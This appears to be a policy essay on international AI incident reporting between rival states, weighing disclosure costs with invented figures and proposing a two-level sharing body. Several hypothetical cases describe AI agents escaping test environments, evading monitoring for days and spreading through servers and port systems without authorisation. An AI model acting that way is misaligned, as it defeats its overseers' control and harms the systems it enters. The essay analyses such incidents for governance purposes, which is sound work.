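
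### What an incident report gives away

IMF members must disclose their reserves and trade figures, which are sometimes embarrassing but seldom help anyone attack them. An AI incident report can be much more revealing. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) note that even unofficial US–China talks could spread knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive capabilities, or unintentionally disclose what one side's systems can do.

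An AI incident report might describe an agent that combined two previously unknown flaws in a common file server, escaped its test environment and ran unnoticed for 60 hours. A rival could learn from it what the model can do, how poorly the developer monitors its tests and, if nobody has repaired the flaws, how to copy the attack.

Reporting can also invite blame for an attack. Few people suspect a foreign government when a bank fails, but LaRoche points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a break-in by an AI agent was an accident. A government might therefore stay silent, although silence would look worse than reporting if the victim traced the agent anyway.

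AI crises can also leave less time to respond. In 2008 officials could use a weekend to arrange a rescue because the markets were closed. AI agents keep working at weekends, and the attack on Hugging Face was over within three days, before anyone had identified whose agents were responsible. A body that consulted its members before acting would often act too late.

### What an AI body could offer its members

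The IMF offers loans and the BIS offers banking services. An AI body would offer neither, so it would need to provide something else that members would not want to lose.

Most countries would benefit from access to powerful models for defence. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that allied defenders need the same capabilities that lead governments to restrict a model, and that the American restrictions of June 2026 punished allies indiscriminately. It recommends that developers keep access open for allied countries' cybersecurity agencies, incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure, even when they must cut off everyone else. An AI body could make this access a benefit of membership.

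That offer would suit Australia or Brazil much better than China. Washington is very unlikely to give Beijing early access to a model like Mythos, and China may not need it for long. The Singapore agenda estimates that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, and several of the leading ones are Chinese.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests another incentive, for a joint project on safety research. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, but member states could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This might attract members in the long run, though a new project would have nothing to license for years.

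Software repairs look like the best thing to offer rival states. According to the Singapore agenda, new AI models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Hospitals in Shanghai and Ohio use much of the same open-source software, so China and the United States both benefit when someone fixes it.

Some evidence suggests that officials would consider this. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel polled seven former American officials with experience of talks with China, and six experts from unofficial AI dialogues, about twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk and using new models to close vulnerabilities in open-source software. Kimmel, a former diplomat, found the participants mostly through personal contacts, so the poll is only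 a rough guide.

Even a finished repair carries some risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Members would therefore have to install repairs quickly. None of these benefits is as compelling as a loan is to a country running out of dollars, so an AI body would have to keep the burden of reporting low.

### When a state would report

A government that learns of an incident can compare what it gains by reporting with what it gives away. It should report when:

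B + (q × F) > C

Here *B* is the expected benefit of containing the incident together, *q* is the chance that others will discover it anyway, and *F* is the penalty if they find that the government hid it. *C* is the expected cost of what the report reveals.

Suppose an American company's AI agent is spreading through servers in several countries, including the United States, where it could do $300 million of damage. A full report includes the agent's logs, the flaws it used and what the model can do. A limited report gives only the time of the incident, the systems affected, the type of failure and the network addresses to block. The figures in this example are invented.

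| Millions of dollars (invented) | Full report | Limited report |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of joint containment | 60 | 36 |
| Expected penalty for concealment | 50 | 50 |
| **Total in favour of reporting** | **110** | **86** |
| Someone exploits the unrepaired flaw | 100 | 10 |
| A rival learns what the model can do | 60 | 10 |
| Blame and lawsuits | 30 | 30 |
| **Total cost of reporting** | **190** | **50** |
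| Decision | Stay silent | Report |

The full report raises the chance of stopping the damage by 20 percentage points, and the limited report by 12. The expected penalty is a 25 per cent chance of discovery multiplied by $200 million. The chance that the flaw enables $1 billion of further damage is 10 per cent after a full report and 1 per cent after a limited one.

Leaving out the details makes the report less useful, but it reduces the disadvantages of sending it by much more. With these figures, a government would send a full report only if the chance of discovery were above 65 per cent, while a 7 per cent chance would be enough for it to send a report without the details.

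A government has less reason to report an incident when all the damage is abroad. It gains nothing from joint containment, and even a limited report is worth sending only if the chance of discovery is above 25 per cent. The Medicare breach was closer to this case. To report, a government in that position would have to fear the penalty for concealment, which it would face only if others could discover the incident.

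Whistleblowers could make discovery more likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would protect employees, contractors and officials who reveal dangerous AI activities, and would void contract terms that forbid such disclosures. China and the United States might both see this rule as an invitation to spy, so it would be hard to include in a modest warning agreement.

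Once the developer has repaired the flaw, the full report costs about $90 million instead of $190 million, so it is worth sending if the agent is still at large. A sensible procedure would therefore require a limited report immediately and the details after the repair.

A government sometimes wants its rival to know about a danger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises that if a US-led project stops training a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the United States should tell China about the pause and, ideally, provide verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability. Disclosure would help the United States because a pause does little good if China carries on.

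An important weakness of the rule is that it treats the state as one decision-maker. The company usually learns of the incident first, and it would face most of the lawsuits while much of the benefit of containment would go to others.

A government could also avoid reporting by never officially deciding that an incident was serious. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies this problem in its own plan for notifying legislatures about offensive AI operations that could harm civilians. The notice would confirm only that a review took place and what it concluded about proportionality, without giving the evidence. Even this notice would be required only if the government itself judged that an operation had reached a certain level.

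A factual trigger would be harder to evade. One likely trigger, which Paul Triolo suggested to VOA, is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Governments could still dispute whether access was authorised, but they would have less room to argue than over a word like "serious". *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* also cites a Canadian practice requiring a government that invokes an exclusion to give its reasons. An AI body could require the same of any member that withheld a report on security grounds.

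### What rivals can safely share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers four risks of such cooperation. Cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage.

They assess four areas of work against these risks and judge two less challenging. One is *verification*, or ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a data centre contains. The other is shared protocols, which include a common definition of an AI incident and rules on who should receive which information. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little.

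Sharing infrastructure and evaluations is harder. A shared computing cluster could also be used to train dangerous systems. Testing a model's hacking ability can require techniques for drawing out its best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own model.

Bucknall and colleagues give two precedents for rivals sharing limited information. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI incident form could similarly limit disclosure by fixing in advance which facts a government must provide. However, the United States left the treaty in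 2020 and Russia in 2021, so it is a weaker precedent for durability.

This research is stronger evidence that two governments could agree on an incident report form than that they would fill one in. They can write a definition using knowledge they already share, but a report on a live incident contains new information. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* found common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese documents, but it set aside topics that would be too sensitive. It too can help officials choose where to begin, but not decide what to disclose in an emergency.

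*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more optimistic. It argues that competitors can share much safety research with little or no competitive disadvantage, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus's collaboration on aviation safety. It also lists shared incident reporting among the priorities that matter in every policy area it covers. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei.

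The comparison with aviation is right about why companies would share safety information, because one company's accident can frighten everyone's customers. It is less convincing about the risk of sharing. A criminal who reads about an AI incident might be able to repeat the attack, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can't bring down a rival's plane by reading a safety report. Aviation regulators can also compel companies to report.

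The World Internet Conference report, which Chinese and British researchers led, also calls for coordinated incident reporting and joint responses. It identifies sharing risk information across borders as a particularly clear gap, though it does not cover military AI. Experts from both countries therefore seem to agree on much. Kimmel's poll is a reason to be cautious about this apparent agreement, since the experts from unofficial dialogues were more optimistic than the former officials on nearly every topic. Kimmel recommends starting with information sharing that requires little of either government, including direct conversations about incidents each has seen, and expanding from there.

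*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China also exchange the locations of major data centres and regular updates on their AI capabilities. These exchanges would reveal more than an occasional warning, but if the two governments were willing to begin them, later incident reports could give away less. Beijing, for example, would already know roughly what an American model could do.

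### Warnings for everyone, details for smaller groups

Limited reports are less risky to share than full ones, which suggests a body with two levels. On the outer level, every member would send and receive short warnings, which the secretariat would pass on without a vote. On the inner level, smaller groups of governments would exchange logs and details of flaws and repairs directly, so a spy in the secretariat would have access to little sensitive information.

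*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar combination for a different purpose. It would pair an international agency with a US-led partnership of allies and companies that would develop frontier AI under strict security. Security vetting can cover people's finances, drug habits and sexual preferences, and can restrict their travel. A crisis team might not need checks this intrusive, but its members would need clearance before an emergency because there would be no time to vet them during one. The paper also warns that facts are checked less under secrecy, which would be dangerous for a small team working through the night.

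Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent gets into port computers in Rotterdam, Santos and Los Angeles. Beijing sends every member a notice saying when it happened, which software is affected, which addresses to block and that the agent is still active. Ports elsewhere can start checking their systems. The Dutch, Brazilian and American governments each ask Beijing for the record of what the agent did in their own port. Dutch and American engineers then compare their records, as they might do anyway. China does not have to join their group, and nobody receives the model.

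This arrangement would need a firm rule that a victim receives the details about its own systems, whoever its allies are. Otherwise the inner level would be an ordinary alliance, and a Chinese hospital whose systems an American AI agent had entered would get only the short notice.

### Objections to the two-level design

Critics could say that the outer level would contain nothing useful, because governments would send everyone only harmless or already public news and share the rest only with friendly governments. The ruthenium release of 2017 supports this worry, since no government admitted even the basic facts.

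But even a short warning would have helped Australia in the Medicare case. The secretariat could also compare the notices each member sent with the incidents that later became public, and publish the results every year. Members could send questions as well as warnings, so that a refusal to answer would be recorded.

These measures would probably help with accidents at private companies but would do little about military systems or deliberate attacks, which a government does not intend to report. The outer level would always have these gaps, and its founders should admit this at the start so that nobody mistakes a lack of warnings for safety.

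Another objection is that countries outside the inner groups would resent them. China was outside the Federal Reserve's swap lines in 2008 and built its own network. Poorer countries might have a stronger complaint. Wilkinson and colleagues note that developing countries mostly lack frontier AI and depend on American or Chinese technology. Governments without engineers who can act on a warning would also get limited use from it.

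Having several inner groups would reduce this resentment. The United States and China could form one on the risk that AI helps terrorists build chemical or biological weapons, one of the leading topics in Kimmel's poll when feasibility and value were combined. The secretariat could employ engineers to help any member that asked. The body could also require each group to release its repairs to everyone by a fixed date. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an AI body could use a much shorter deadline.

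China might still object to a group of American allies that exchanged details without it. But China would also want to keep some information within its own groups, and governments would probably stop sending details if every member had to receive all of them.
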